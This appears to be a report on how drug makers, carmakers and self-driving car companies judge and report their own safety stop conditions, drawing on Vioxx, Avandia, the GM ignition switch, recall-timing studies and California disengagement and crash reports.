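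VIGOR's results could mean that Vioxx caused heart attacks or that naproxen prevented them, as aspirin does. The trial's researchers favored the second explanation. *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors* notes that VIGOR had no placebo group, so it could not show which explanation was right. The FDA also had the results. According to *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance*, the agency prepared two reports on possible heart risks in February 2001, then required precautions on the label but not the further safety trials that outside scientists wanted.

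Merck's trials of whether Vioxx slowed or prevented Alzheimer's disease compared the drug with a placebo, so naproxen could not explain a difference between the groups. *Reporting Mortality Findings in Trials of Rofecoxib for Alzheimer Disease* (Psaty and Kronmal, 2008) uses Merck's internal documents and data files to reconstruct what the company knew. Kronmal first saw this material while working for a lawyer who was suing Merck, which is a reason for some caution, though the central figures are Merck's own.

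On April 8, 2001, a Merck statistician summarized the deaths in two of the trials, protocol 091, which had finished, and protocol 078, which was still running. Across both trials, 34 of 1,069 patients assigned to Vioxx had died, compared with 12 of 1,078 assigned to placebo. After adjusting for age and sex, the statistician estimated that the risk of death was 2.99 times as high on Vioxx as on placebo, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.55 to 5.77. The exact multiple was uncertain, but chance alone was unlikely to explain the difference.

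Three months later, Merck sent the FDA a safety update with different totals.

| Trial | Merck's internal analysis, April 2001 (deaths on Vioxx / placebo) | Merck's report to the FDA, July 2001 (deaths on Vioxx / placebo) |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol 091 | 13 / 3 | 14 / 8 |
| Protocol 078 | 21 / 9 | 15 / 9 |
| Both | 34 / 12 | 29 / 17 |

The numbers in both columns may be correct, because the two analyses counted deaths differently. The April analysis used intention-to-treat, which counts deaths by the group to which a patient was assigned, even if the patient had since stopped taking the pills. For protocol 078, the July report appears to have counted only deaths during treatment or within 14 days of stopping, which narrowed the gap between Vioxx and placebo by removing six deaths from the Vioxx side and none from the placebo side. For protocol 091, it extended the count to three months after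 the trial ended, which also narrowed the gap, because the placebo total rose from three to eight while the Vioxx total rose by one.

Counting only deaths during treatment can be reasonable, since a drug that has left the body may no longer do harm. But this method misses patients who feel ill, stop taking the drug and later die from its effects. Merck had less freedom than usual to choose this method, because the plan for these trials called for an intention-to-treat analysis of safety. The July report didn't clearly explain how Merck had calculated its totals, and it concluded that the deaths did "not identify a specific increased risk with rofecoxib".

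By November 2001, the two methods no longer gave very different results. Slides for an internal Merck meeting that month combined these two trials with another Alzheimer's trial and showed a risk of death about two and a half times as high on Vioxx by either method. The same month, a journal published an analysis of heart risks in 23 Vioxx trials, with five Merck employees among the authors. The analysis included the two Alzheimer's trials but didn't report their total deaths.

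The FDA noticed the excess even in the July figures. On December 5 it asked Merck whether the bodies overseeing the trials knew about the excess and had commented on the ethics of continuing protocol 078. Merck replied that the differences were small and "most consistent with chance fluctuations". It had not told the ethics boards at the trial sites because it did not believe anyone had identified a safety issue. The trial had no independent monitoring board to review the deaths and recommend stopping.

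This is close to a pure test of a self-assessed stop condition, because a sponsor must end a trial if it determines that the drug poses an unreasonable and significant risk to participants. Merck determined that Vioxx did not, and the trial went on for about two more years. In 2002 the company asked participants to consent to an extension. During the extra time, 20 more patients died on Vioxx and 12 on placebo. Merck gave the FDA the intention-to-treat data in 2003, without detailed analysis or comment. Kronmal analyzed the complete data and found 57 deaths on Vioxx, 21 of them from heart disease, and 29 on placebo, 6 of them from heart disease.

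Merck's defenders could say that the early numbers were small, that the trials weren't designed to measure deaths, and that the participants were elderly people with memory problems, not typical arthritis patients. These points carry some weight against the claim that Merck should have withdrawn Vioxx from the market in April 2001, but much less as a defense of continuing protocol 078, whose participants were exactly the people in whom the excess had appeared. They were also getting little benefit from the drug. Protocol 091 had shown none, and in protocol 078 patients on Vioxx received more diagnoses of Alzheimer's disease than those on placebo.

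Merck took Vioxx off the market in September 2004, within about a week of a large trial ending early. An outside safety board had recommended ending the trial because patients on the drug had more heart attacks and strokes. Merck made the decision to withdraw the drug itself, without an order from the FDA, but the board had already judged the evidence.

People still disagree about whether Merck could have withdrawn Vioxx sooner, partly because they disagree about what to measure. In November 2004 Merck's chief executive told a Senate committee that, until the halted trial, the company's combined trials had shown no difference between Vioxx and placebo in confirmed heart events, according to Medical Xpress (2009). Joseph Ross and colleagues later pooled 30 placebo-controlled Merck trials with 20,152 participants, counting deaths from any cause and the heart and clotting problems that investigators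 had reported. According to HealthDay, they found that the increased risk was detectable in the data nearly three and a half years before the withdrawal. Both statements can be true, because confirmed events are only the reported events that passed a further review. Ross and his colleagues also had the advantage of already knowing about the risk when they chose what to pool. But Merck had all the same trials, and nothing required it to choose in advance which count would determine whether it withdrew the drug.

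### Avandia: a signal that later weakened

GlaxoSmithKline reported some of its evidence about rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug it sold as Avandia, and withheld other evidence. In August 2006 it gave the FDA its own analysis of 42 trials, which found that patients on the drug had about 30 percent more heart problems caused by poor blood supply. The FDA was slow to tell the public, and public debate began only in May 2007, when outside researchers published a similar analysis.

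But in 2012 the company pleaded guilty to leaving certain safety data on Avandia out of its reports to the FDA between 2001 and 2007. The missing material included studies it had done because European regulators were worried about the drug's effect on the heart. The plea was part of a $3 billion settlement that also covered other drugs and charges.

The company didn't end sales on its own initiative. According to Andrews, the FDA heavily restricted Avandia in 2010, after researchers had connected the drug with 47,000 heart attacks, strokes and cases of heart failure. In 2013 the FDA lifted those restrictions after concluding that the drug did not increase heart risks.

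If the FDA's later view is right, GlaxoSmithKline was correct to doubt that the drug was dangerous, and a rule that forced a stop at the first worrying analysis would have deprived some patients of a useful treatment. Being right about the risk would not excuse the missing data, which the FDA needed to check the company's judgment. In 2007, neither the company nor the FDA could have known how the question would turn out.

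### Approvals that depend on a later trial

Much of the argument over both drugs was about when evidence of harm is strong enough to act on. The US accelerated approval program sets a clearer test. It allows the FDA to let a company sell a drug for a serious condition based on early evidence, such as shrinking tumors, that the drug will probably help patients. The company must then run another trial to confirm the benefit. If that trial fails, the FDA may withdraw the approval.

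This kind of approval is the closest thing in drug law to a permission that should end if the evidence is bad. Unlike with an AI lab's promise, the trigger is usually a lack of benefit rather than a danger, and the company is not the final judge. But the company normally runs the trial and can give up the approval without waiting for an order.

Some companies voluntarily give up a drug's approval for a particular use after follow-up trials fail. Bristol Myers Squibb did this at the end of 2020 with its cancer drug Opdivo for small cell lung cancer, about two years after the trials had failed. AstraZeneca did the same with Imfinzi for advanced bladder cancer in February 2021, about a year after its trial failed. Both companies consulted the FDA, which was then reviewing similar approvals across the industry, and both kept selling the drugs for other cancers.

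The case of Makena, which the FDA approved in 2011 to reduce premature births, went differently. The confirmatory trial of about 1,700 women, reported in 2019, found that the drug did not reduce premature births or improve the babies' health. The FDA's drug center proposed withdrawal in October 2020, and the manufacturer asked for a hearing. It argued that most of the women in the trial lived outside the United States and had a lower risk of premature birth, so the drug might still help American women at higher risk. The argument had some basis, since the earlier trial had found a benefit in a higher-risk group.

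At the hearing in October 2022, the outside advisers voted 14 to 1 for withdrawal. In March 2023, the manufacturer offered to withdraw Makena but wanted time to wind down sales. The drug stayed on sale until the FDA ordered it off the market the following month, about four years after the trial had failed.

Three cases are too few to show how often companies withdraw products voluntarily, but they suggest that companies accept losing one use of a successful product more readily than losing the product itself. Makena also shows that a company can still dispute a result after a trial misses a threshold fixed in advance. The company questioned whether the trial had tested the right patients.

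### Where drug makers were reliable

Drug makers did best at reporting, one of the six steps from evidence to a stop. Once a company had accepted that a case was serious, unexpected and valid, it usually reported the case on time. Reporting requires little judgment and has a numerical deadline, and a single report rarely threatens a product. But about one report in ten was late, and companies did not send the most serious ones any faster.

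Drug makers were less dependable at the two earlier steps. Large companies collect an enormous amount of evidence, but some of it can go unchecked for side effects, as it did in Roche's patient program. Novo Nordisk made a classification error when it rejected a report of a stroke. Both failures look more like the result of bad systems than deceit, and in each case an inspection uncovered the reports.

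The weakest step was deciding whether the evidence had crossed the threshold. In April 2001 Merck had an analysis that pointed to a large excess of deaths, but it continued the trial based on its own opinion that there was no safety issue. Such cases become known mainly when they go badly, so the record can't show how often drug makers misjudge the threshold, but it does show that those that did were able to continue for years.

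Drug makers stopped faster once someone else had judged that the condition for stopping had been met, as when Merck withdrew Vioxx, though Makena's manufacturer resisted even then. There is little evidence about how drug makers decide to resume. The FDA lifted the restrictions on Avandia, which the company could not have done itself.

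## How carmakers decide that a defect requires a recall

Merck had trouble with Vioxx when someone had to judge whether the evidence was bad enough. Under US car law, almost everything depends on that judgment. In a safety recall, a carmaker declares that a defect poses an unreasonable risk to safety, which commits it to repairing the cars. This costs far more than filing a side effect report, so carmakers' records are better evidence of whether firms will declare that a stop condition has been met when doing so hurts them.

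### The duty and its deadline

The regulator is the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). It doesn't approve cars before they go on sale, as the FDA does with drugs, so it has to look for defects in cars that people are already driving. The maker usually sees more of the evidence. Damavandi and Astvansh, in *Unveiling Regulatory Operations*, collected the agency's files on 628 investigations it opened between 2009 and 2021. By the time NHTSA opened an investigation, it had received an average of 44 complaints about the problem, while the maker had received 222.

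A maker that suspects a defect investigates at its own pace, and Mao, Dong and Lee's *Before It's Too Late* models how much effort it puts in as a business decision. Once the maker determines that a car has a safety defect, it has five business days to notify NHTSA, according to the description of NHTSA's *recalls data*. In the notice, the maker must identify the cars, estimate what percentage of them have the defect, explain how it will fix them, and give a chronology of the main events that led to its decision. These requirements are listed in *NHTSA Has Options to Improve the Safety Defect Recall Process* (2011), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

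According to NHTSA's *2024 annual recalls report*, dealers can't sell affected new cars until they are repaired, and the maker must write to owners of cars already sold within 60 days of filing its report. If the repair isn't ready by then, the maker sends an interim letter and a second one later. Owners can ignore both letters, and GAO found that, on average, makers had repaired only about 70 percent of recalled vehicles 18 months after a recall began. Unlike NHTSA, Germany's regulator can revoke the registration of an unrepaired car that endangers other people, and it did so more than 1,000 times in 2010.

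The weak point in the American rule is that the five days start only when the company decides on a recall. Suppose an engineer reports in March 2019 that a fuel hose may leak. The company spends three years on tests and meetings, and a committee votes for a recall on a Monday in June 2022. If the notice reaches NHTSA by the following Monday, the company has formally met its deadline, and anyone who compares only the dates of the vote and the notice will think it acted promptly. Deadlines that run from the receipt of information, such as those for drugs on sale and those in NHTSA's separate order on automated-car crashes, don't leave this gap.

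NHTSA doesn't have to accept the date a carmaker gives for its decision. It also treats a notice as late if the carmaker should have decided sooner. In 2010 it twice fined Toyota the maximum, $16.375 million, for late notice of defects involving accelerator pedals. But to bring such a case, the agency has to reconstruct what the company knew and argue about when a reasonable company would have decided.

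### How long the decision takes

The chronologies that carmakers file cover some of the time that the five-day deadline does not. In *The Recall Decision Exposed*, Astvansh, Ball and Josefy (2022) coded the filings for 2,120 recalls that 27 carmakers began between 2009 and 2018. For each recall, they recorded when the carmaker learned of the defect, when it decided on a recall, what happened in between, and whether the recall was associated with a supplier.

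Damavandi and Astvansh matched 140 of these recalls to NHTSA investigations. In those cases, makers took an average of 579 days, about 19 months, to get from awareness of the defect to a recall. The average was 481 days for preliminary evaluations, in which NHTSA mainly asks the maker for information, and 785 days for engineering analyses, in which the agency tests the cars itself.

The standard deviation, a measure of spread, was 646 days, larger than the average of 579 days. These waits are rarely if ever negative, so a few very long delays must have pulled the average up, and the typical recall in this group probably took less than 579 days.

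The group isn't typical of the industry either. NHTSA tends to investigate when it suspects that a maker is overlooking a problem, and difficult cases take anyone longer. Recalls that makers began without an investigation may have been much faster. Still, an outsider had reason to doubt the maker's judgment in the investigated cases, and a regulator or board member would most want to know about those.

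Ni and Huang (2018) studied 1,251 recalls from 2000 to 2012 and found that carmakers took longer to decide on a recall when the fault came from a supplier, when it lay in the design, and when the recall covered more models. They also took longer when someone outside the company had reported the defect. Carmakers with more past recalls decided faster.

Several of these results have ordinary explanations. A carmaker that buys a part may have to wait for the supplier's data, and the two companies may disagree about who should pay. Practice should make a company better at running recalls. The response to outsiders could be slower because their reports are vaguer than those of the company's own engineers, or because the company is less willing to believe them.

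Meike Eilert and colleagues examined 381 NHTSA investigations that ended in recalls. According to Damavandi and Astvansh's summary of the results, carmakers took longer to issue a recall after an investigation opened when the defect could cause more serious harm. Similarly, drug companies sent reports of deaths no faster than other reports. Serious defects may take more engineering to understand, but each month of delay also puts drivers at greater risk than it would with a minor defect.

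Early evidence is often ambiguous. If 40 owners complain that their engines have cut out, the cause might be bad fuel, a failing fuel pump, a loose wire or a worn ignition lock. Jia (2024), in *Management of Product Recall in the Automobile Industry*, analyzed the text of owners' complaints before 991 recalls between 1993 and 2019. Makers decided faster when the complaints closely matched the defect they eventually announced, and more slowly when the complaints were ambiguous about what was wrong. Honest investigators would also take longer when complaints are ambiguous, so at least part of the delay is probably careful checking. A maker that recalls too early may replace the wrong part, or alarm owners before it has a repair to offer.

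But ambiguity can't explain all of the delay. Xie (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Disclosure Timing*, found that carmakers delayed large safety recalls when they needed to refinance old long-term debt that was coming due. The repayment dates were fixed years earlier and have no bearing on whether a part is dangerous. The pattern seems to come from the carmakers, because NHTSA did not time its investigations around the debt. Xie also found that the carmakers' own chronologies were consistent with the pattern.

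### Recalls that come in clusters

Carmakers may also time their recalls by watching one another. Researchers at Indiana University and four other universities analyzed 3,117 American car recalls from 1966 to 2013. According to ExpertFile's *Study of auto recalls shows carmakers delay announcements* (2021), 73 percent of the recalls fell into 266 clusters. On average, a cluster formed after 16 days without a recall, lasted 34 days, and contained seven or eight recalls besides the one that started it.

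The first firm to announce a recall in a cluster of recalls had the largest fall in share price, which differed from the falls of the firms that followed by as much as 67 percent. The advantage of following shrank as the cluster went on, and the first firm lost more when more time had passed since the previous cluster. Astvansh and Eshghi (2022) estimate that a recall costs a carmaker an average of 0.22 percent of its market value, or $81 million, so waiting for another firm to go first could save a carmaker tens of millions of dollars.

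George Ball, one of the researchers, concluded that carmakers are "either consciously or unconsciously" delaying recalls until they can hide them among other companies' recalls. But some clustering would happen even if every carmaker ignored the others. The 3,117 recalls over 48 years average about one every six days, and chance alone would produce quiet periods followed by runs of announcements.

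The pattern around Toyota is less likely to be chance. Toyota announced some of the fewest recalls, yet 31 percent of them set off a cluster, compared with 5 to 9 percent for every other firm. Many of the rivals that followed probably already had evidence of a defect and chose when to announce the recall. A recall by a company with an excellent reputation might prompt rivals to check their own cars, which would be a good thing, but rivals followed even when their defects were unrelated to Toyota's, and few companies can find a new defect, investigate it and decide on a recall within 34 days.

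Waiting for another firm to issue a recall first is unlikely to explain most of the delay, though. That wait is usually only a few weeks, while the average delay in the investigated cases was 19 months.

The researchers thought that better data would discourage the practice. Kaitlin Wowak, a co-author, said that NHTSA "does not require firms to provide defect awareness dates", according to Notre Dame's Mendoza School of Business. The FDA does require them for the recalls it oversees, so it can measure how long a company took to issue a recall after learning of a defect.

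Wowak's statement can be reconciled with *The Recall Decision Exposed*, which gives an awareness date for recalls by 27 carmakers. NHTSA has no separate field for the date, but makers have to file the chronology, and a researcher can usually find the date by reading each account and deciding which event counts as becoming aware. NHTSA had not done this. The researchers learned from a senior leader in its recall division that the agency did not have these data in a form it could analyze, so it had no practical way to compare one maker's delays with another's.

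The maker also writes the chronology and chooses where to begin it. A start date taken from the chronology is more likely to be too late than too early, so the true delays may be longer than 579 days. In February 2014, for example, General Motors filed a chronology that began in 2004 for its recall of cars with faulty ignition switches. The next month it filed another that began in 2001.

### The GM ignition switch

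The ignition switch in the Chevrolet Cobalt, the Saturn Ion and several other small cars let the key turn too easily. A heavy key ring or a bump in the road could turn the key out of the "run" position while the car was moving. The engine then cut out, the driver lost power steering and power brakes, and the airbags would not inflate in a crash.

Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, investigated the case for GM's board and reported in 2014. He found that the engineer responsible for the switch had approved it in 2002 even though tests showed the key turned more easily than GM's specification allowed. When the Cobalt went on sale in 2004, customers, journalists and GM staff reported cars stalling on the road. GM opened an engineering inquiry that November and closed it the following March without a fix, on the grounds that possible solutions would take too long and cost too much.

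GM could weigh the cost because its staff had classified the stalls as a matter of customer convenience. They reasoned that a driver whose engine had cut out could still steer and brake, with more effort. If they had classified the stalls as a safety problem, GM would have had to recall the cars whatever the price, and an improved switch that added about 90 cents to the cost of each car would have looked cheap. The law requires a recall only for defects related to safety, so while the stalls were classified as a convenience issue, GM could receive any number of reports of stalling without having to consider a recall.

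The label was wrong because the engineers handling the stalling complaints did not know, or did not consider, that the airbags switched off when the key was out of the "run" position. GM had designed the airbags this way so that they wouldn't inflate in a parked car. A Wisconsin state trooper made the connection in a 2007 report on a fatal crash, years before GM's investigators did.

GM also made the evidence harder to interpret. In December 2005 it told dealers to advise customers to take heavy items off their key rings. Valukas reported that GM staff kept the word "stall" out of the bulletin because they thought it might suggest a safety problem. In 2006 the engineer approved a stronger switch but kept the old part number. Investigators later noticed that airbags had failed in crashes of older Cobalts but not in those of 2008 and later models. They couldn't explain the difference because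 the unchanged part number indicated that all the cars had the same switch.

GM's formal investigation of the airbag failures began in 2011 and moved slowly between committees and departments. In 2013 an outside engineer found the explanation when he took apart an old switch and a new one and saw that they were different. He was working for the parents of Brooke Melton, who were suing GM over her death in a Cobalt in 2010. A GM committee discussed the problem that December and asked for more analysis. The committee decided on a recall on January 31, 2014, and GM notified NHTSA on February 7.

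How late GM was depends on when one starts counting.

| Possible starting point | Date | Time until GM notified NHTSA |
|---|---|---|
| GM report of trouble with the switch in a Saturn Ion before production | 2001 | About 13 years |
| First engineering inquiry into Cobalts stalling | November 2004 | More than 9 years |
| Some GM employees knew that the switch could disable airbags, according to the 2015 settlement | Spring 2012 | Almost 2 years |
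| GM's committee decided on a recall | January 31, 2014 | 5 working days |

GM notified NHTSA on the last day the law allowed, counting from the committee's decision. NHTSA did not accept that starting point. In May 2014 GM agreed to pay a $35 million penalty, then the maximum, and admitted that it had failed to notify the agency in time. The recall grew from the first group of Cobalts and similar cars to about 2.6 million vehicles. GM's compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths.

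GM's motives probably changed over the years. Valukas found no evidence that any employee had knowingly traded safety for cost. GM paid for his investigation, but the finding fits the early period fairly well, when the staff who called the stalls an inconvenience appear to have misunderstood their own product. It fits the last two years less well, because GM admitted that it failed to disclose a deadly defect to NHTSA between the spring of 2012 and February 2014. GM made that admission in September 2015, when it agreed to forfeit $900 million to settle federal criminal charges, but prosecutors charged no individual employees.

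An honest mistake in classifying the defect thus did more damage than the later concealment, at least in years of delay. An auditor would also have had difficulty catching the mistake by checking whether GM followed its own rules, because GM's process was for safety defects and its staff did not think they were dealing with one.

### How well the regulator works as a backstop

Carmakers declare most recalls without waiting for the government. NHTSA's records contained 28,231 recalls in August 2024, including recalls of equipment such as tires and child seats. Damavandi and Astvansh found that 17.4 percent of them followed an investigation by the agency. In the set of 2,120 recalls from 2009 to 2018, the figure was about 12 percent. NHTSA very rarely orders a recall. GAO reported that by 2011 the agency had ordered seven in its history, all before 2000.

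The strongest point in the carmakers' favor is that in more than 23,000 cases a company decided without an investigation that a defect required a recall, although the recall meant paying for repairs and often lowered its share price. The GM case does not show that carmakers generally hide defects.

But a company that issues a recall without an investigation may still have acted late, or under pressure from a lawsuit or a newspaper. GM's ignition switch recall counts among the 83 percent because NHTSA never opened a formal investigation of the switch before GM announced the recall. The percentage also leaves out defects that neither the carmaker nor the agency ever identified.

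NHTSA closed 577 investigations between 2009 and May 2021, and 309 of them led to at least one recall. Some of these investigations were checks on earlier recalls, but most were preliminary evaluations of suspected defects that no one had yet declared. In 290 of the 577, the maker had begun a related recall before the agency finished investigating.

Carmakers told GAO that they agree to a recall once NHTSA has decided it is necessary, even if they think the agency is wrong, because a public fight would hurt them more than the recall. NHTSA also prefers persuasion, because proving a case in court takes years and a lot of staff. A carmaker that contests an order can delay the recall and keep selling the cars until the court rules. The FDA, by contrast, can require an immediate recall of food or medical devices, even if the company challenges it.

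It is less clear that the threat of an investigation makes companies recall cars on their own. Ahmet Colak and Robert Bray modeled the choices of 17 carmakers and concluded that they start recalls to prevent more reports of defects, not to get ahead of a forced recall. Khimendra Singh and Rajdeep Grewal found that makers that spent more on lobbying NHTSA had fewer recalls, both voluntary and government-influenced, although the effect was weaker for defects that were severe or attracted media coverage. Lobbying might reduce recalls by helping the agency understand technical disputes, but it would be optimistic to assume that it has no other influence.

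NHTSA is also slow to open investigations. The median time from the first complaint was 567 days, and one case took nearly 16 years. The agency first scores each complaint by how badly the defect could hurt someone and whether a driver would notice it in time. It then gathers more evidence and decides whether to open a preliminary evaluation. Investigations opened fell from 65 in 2015 to 28 in 2016, and to 12 in 2020, when the pandemic may have contributed.

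NHTSA aims to complete a preliminary evaluation in 120 days and an engineering analysis in a year. A 2023 government audit of a sample of investigations from 2018 and 2019 found that preliminary evaluations took an average of 617 days and engineering analyses 1,001 days, according to Insurance Journal's *Report Says NHTSA Fails to Meet Internal Timelines in Defect Probes*. At that pace, the two stages together would take almost four and a half years, and NHTSA can't seek to force a recall until it has investigated.

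The audit's sample may make the agency look slower than it usually is. In the files that Damavandi and Astvansh collected, which cover more than twelve years, preliminary evaluations took an average of 203 days and engineering analyses 539. These lower averages are still far above the agency's targets. The typical investigation became longer over the years the files cover, so the audit's later dates may explain part of the difference.

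Sophie Shulman, NHTSA's deputy administrator, responded to the audit by saying that missing an internal target did not show that the agency's interventions were inadequate. She said NHTSA does not wait for an investigation to close before holding a maker accountable. The 290 recalls that began before an investigation ended partly support this claim. Staff told the auditors that they had too few people and a large volume of correspondence, and NHTSA wanted 26 more employees to find defects and manage recalls.

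The agency also missed the ignition switch defect, partly because, like GM's engineers, it did not understand how the key's position affected the airbags. In 2007 one of its officials proposed investigating airbags that had failed to inflate in Cobalts and Ions, but a review panel rejected the proposal. NHTSA reconsidered in 2010 but again did not investigate. A regulator that has the same incomplete understanding as the firm is unlikely to catch the firm's mistakes, even if it would be good at catching dishonesty.

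Penalties for late recalls have grown. In 2011 NHTSA could impose at most $17.35 million for a related series of violations, far less than the $81 million that an average recall costs shareholders. Congress raised the limit to $105 million in 2015. In November 2024, four years after recalling cars with faulty rearview cameras, Ford agreed to a penalty of up to $165 million. NHTSA had found that Ford was too slow to recall the cars and had given the agency inaccurate information about recalls. Ford had to pay $65 million and spend another $45 million on improvements, including better ways of analyzing data to find defects. NHTSA deferred the remaining $55 million on the condition that Ford keep to the agreement.

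## How self-driving car companies report disengagements and crashes

California set no limit on how many disengagements a self-driving car company could have, so a company lost almost nothing by reporting one, whereas a carmaker that declares a safety defect has to pay for repairs. According to the California State Assembly paper, the DMV had acted against self-driving companies only twice by June 2026, because of the Pony.AI and Cruise crashes. Pony.AI's car hit a road divider and a sign within 2.5 seconds of its automated system shutting down. The disengagement was part of what went wrong, but the state acted because of the crash, and it never ended a permit because of a disengagement rate alone.

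The reports are therefore a better test of whether companies are candid than of whether they are willing to stop. Companies have more reason to be less candid in crash reports, since they can lose their permits over a crash.

### Which takeovers counted

The California Code of Regulations defined a disengagement as a switch out of automated driving after a technical failure or when necessary for safety. Each company listed these events every year, giving the type of road, the cause in plain language, and whether the car or a person initiated the switch.

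Driver takeovers left the most room for judgment. If a cyclist swerved around a parked van and the test driver grabbed the wheel, nobody could observe what the car would have done. The company had to decide afterward whether safety required the takeover or the driver was only being careful, and it reported only the takeovers it judged necessary.

Google, whose car project later became Waymo, listed 341 disengagements in its first report, which covered the period to November 2015. Of these, 272 were technical failures and 69 were takeovers for safety. Google replayed the 69 takeovers in a simulator and found that in 13 of them the car would have hit something if the driver had not stepped in. Simulation is probably more reliable than asking drivers for their opinion, but Google had built the simulator, and outsiders could not rerun it to check the results.

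Even the California DMV has described its old definition of a disengagement more broadly than it was written. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* for the 2026 rules describes the old rule as covering any deactivation, "including precautionary or routine interventions". If the DMV could read the rule that broadly, two honest companies could easily have counted disengagements differently.

Most studies of the reports take each company's classification as given. Francesca Favarò and two colleagues reviewed the reports from 2014 to 2017, called the data fragmented, and criticized the regulations behind them. Researchers could directly test whether companies classify takeovers the same way by showing several companies the same recordings and comparing which takeovers each would report. Nobody appears to have published such a test, so it is unclear how much of the difference between two companies'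 rates comes from their cars and how much from their classification.

### What the 2019 figures can and cannot show

Hawkins collected the figures for 2019 in *Everyone hates California's self-driving car reports*. Multiplying each company's disengagement rate by its mileage gives about 110 disengagements for Waymo, 68 for Cruise, and 142 for Aurora, a smaller company.

| Company | Miles in automated mode | Disengagements per 1,000 miles | Disengagements |
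|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 1.45 million | 0.076 | About 110 |
| Cruise | 831,040 | 0.082 | 68 |
| Baidu | 108,300 | 0.055 | 6 |
| Lyft | 42,930 | 38.8 | 1,666 |
| Aurora | 13,429 | 10.6 | 142 |
| Tesla | 12.2 | 0 | 0 |

A safety ranking based on these disengagement rates would put Tesla first, because it made one demonstration run around its headquarters without a disengagement. Baidu would come second with six events.

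Waymo's disengagement rate was slightly lower than Cruise's, but the difference is too small to show that Waymo's cars performed better. If Cruise had classified six of its 68 disengagements as merely cautious, its rate would have been lower than Waymo's. With so few events, chance could also produce a gap this size.

Aurora's disengagement rate was about 140 times Waymo's. Aurora said that a single software problem, which it fixed during the year, had caused a quarter of its disengagements. Without those, its rate would have been about 8 per 1,000 miles. Aurora drove less than 1 percent as far as Waymo, so one bug could change its rate a lot.

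The rates also depend on where companies drive. Suppose two companies have identical cars that need a takeover every 10,000 miles on freeways and every 1,000 miles in cities, and each drives 100,000 miles. A company that drives 90 percent of its miles on freeways and the rest in cities will report 19 disengagements, while one that does the reverse will report 91. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies self-driving cars, told Hawkins that he could make himself look good by driving easy freeway miles in California and doing his real testing elsewhere.

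A company could also lower its disengagement rate by telling test drivers to wait longer before they take over, which would make its tests more dangerous. Smith called comparisons between companies "worse than meaningless" because of such incentives.

Companies also criticized the disengagement metric. Waymo said that it "does not provide relevant insights" into its technology, Cruise called the metric's value for judging readiness a myth, and Aurora called the reports misguided. Waymo and Cruise had some of the best rates in the state, so it would be unfair to dismiss their complaint as an excuse for poor results. Smith wanted companies to release detailed summaries of their testing instead, with context, and said that none had.

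The reports were more useful for following one company over time. Cruise had 68 disengagements in 2019, 43 in the first half and 25 in the second. If it drove a similar number of miles on similar streets in both halves and did not change how it counted disengagements, its cars were improving. An outsider would have to ask Cruise whether these conditions held.

### Driving that the reports left out

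According to the California DMV, the disengagement reports left out commercial service, simulations, private roads and tests in other states. They also left out any system below Level 3 on the automation scale published by SAE International, an engineering society. A Level 2 car can steer and brake, but the driver must always watch the road. At Level 3, the car does all the driving in some conditions, and the driver can look away until the car signals the driver to take over.

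Because commercial service was exempt, disengagement reports covered a shrinking share of driving as the industry grew and more of the public was exposed to it. All companies together logged about 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025. Waymo alone drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and September 2025, including 32.3 million with passengers, according to the California State Assembly paper.

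In 2018 the campaign group Consumer Watchdog argued that companies should keep filing disengagement reports once they put cars into service, as Automotive Testing Technology International reported. A later bill in the California Legislature would have required companies to report crashes and disengagements in both testing and commercial service. The governor vetoed it over concerns about the timeline, according to SFCTA's *San Francisco County Transportation Authority Feedback on Proposed Regulations* (2025).

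The DMV had to learn about some serious problems from social media and the news. When the power failed across much of San Francisco on December 20, 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to get cars moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes. City officials had earlier kept their own record of stalled cars from 911 calls, but they thought it covered only a fraction of the total, because many cars stalled late at night when few people were around to call.

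Tesla's customers do a great deal of automated driving that never appeared in these reports. They use a system called Full Self-Driving on ordinary streets. Tesla told the DMV that the system is Level 2 because the driver must supervise it at all times, so the company had no duty to report when customers took over.

Tesla has a reasonable case for calling its system Level 2, because the SAE scale classifies a system by what its maker designed it to do. Customers also take over for trivial reasons, such as preferring a different route, so a count of their takeovers would be hard to interpret. But relying on the maker's intentions leaves the classification largely to the maker, and Tesla had chosen a product name that suggested more than Level 2. In December 2025 the DMV adopted a judge's decision that Tesla's use of "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" in its marketing had been misleading.

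The 2026 rules give the regulator more power to decide whether a car has features at Level 3 or above, whatever the company calls them. California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) explains that the department may use any relevant information to do so. The final version gives examples, including the company's own demonstrations and media reports.

### Tesla's late crash reports

Companies have less discretion in classifying crashes than disengagements, because somebody usually notices the damage. California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Collisions* gave companies ten days to report any test-car crash that caused injury or property damage. Since 2021, a federal order from NHTSA has also required companies to report certain crashes involving self-driving cars or Level 2 driver-assistance systems. Companies at first had one day to report the most serious crashes after learning of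 them, which NHTSA extended to five days in June 2025.

In August 2025 NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla because many of its reports had arrived several months or more after the crashes. Most of these reports were subject to the one-day or five-day deadline. Tesla had sent many in a single batch and others one at a time. It blamed the delays on a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed. NHTSA wanted to check that explanation and find out whether any reports were still missing.

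The batch fits Tesla's explanation fairly well, since repairing a broken data feed would reveal many old crashes at once. But if Tesla could go months without noticing that it had stopped reporting serious crashes on time, its reports during that period were a poor guide to how often its cars crashed.

NHTSA had found a more basic problem with Tesla's data in April 2024, when it closed an earlier investigation of Autopilot. In most cases, Tesla received crash data only when an airbag or a similar device had gone off, and NHTSA estimated that airbags deploy in only 18 percent of crashes reported to the police. Tesla also missed crashes if the car had no cellular signal or the impact had damaged its antenna. A company has to report only the crashes it learns about, so a company that collects data poorly can file fewer reports without missing a deadline.

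### Cruise and the missing 20 feet

Cruise, which General Motors largely owned, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. In August 2023, just after the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) let it expand its paid service to all hours, Cruise cars blocked emergency crews, froze at intersections and collided with a fire truck. At the time, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) could only suspend or revoke a permit outright. According to the California State Assembly paper, the DMV instead negotiated a voluntary 50 percent cut in the fleet with Cruise.

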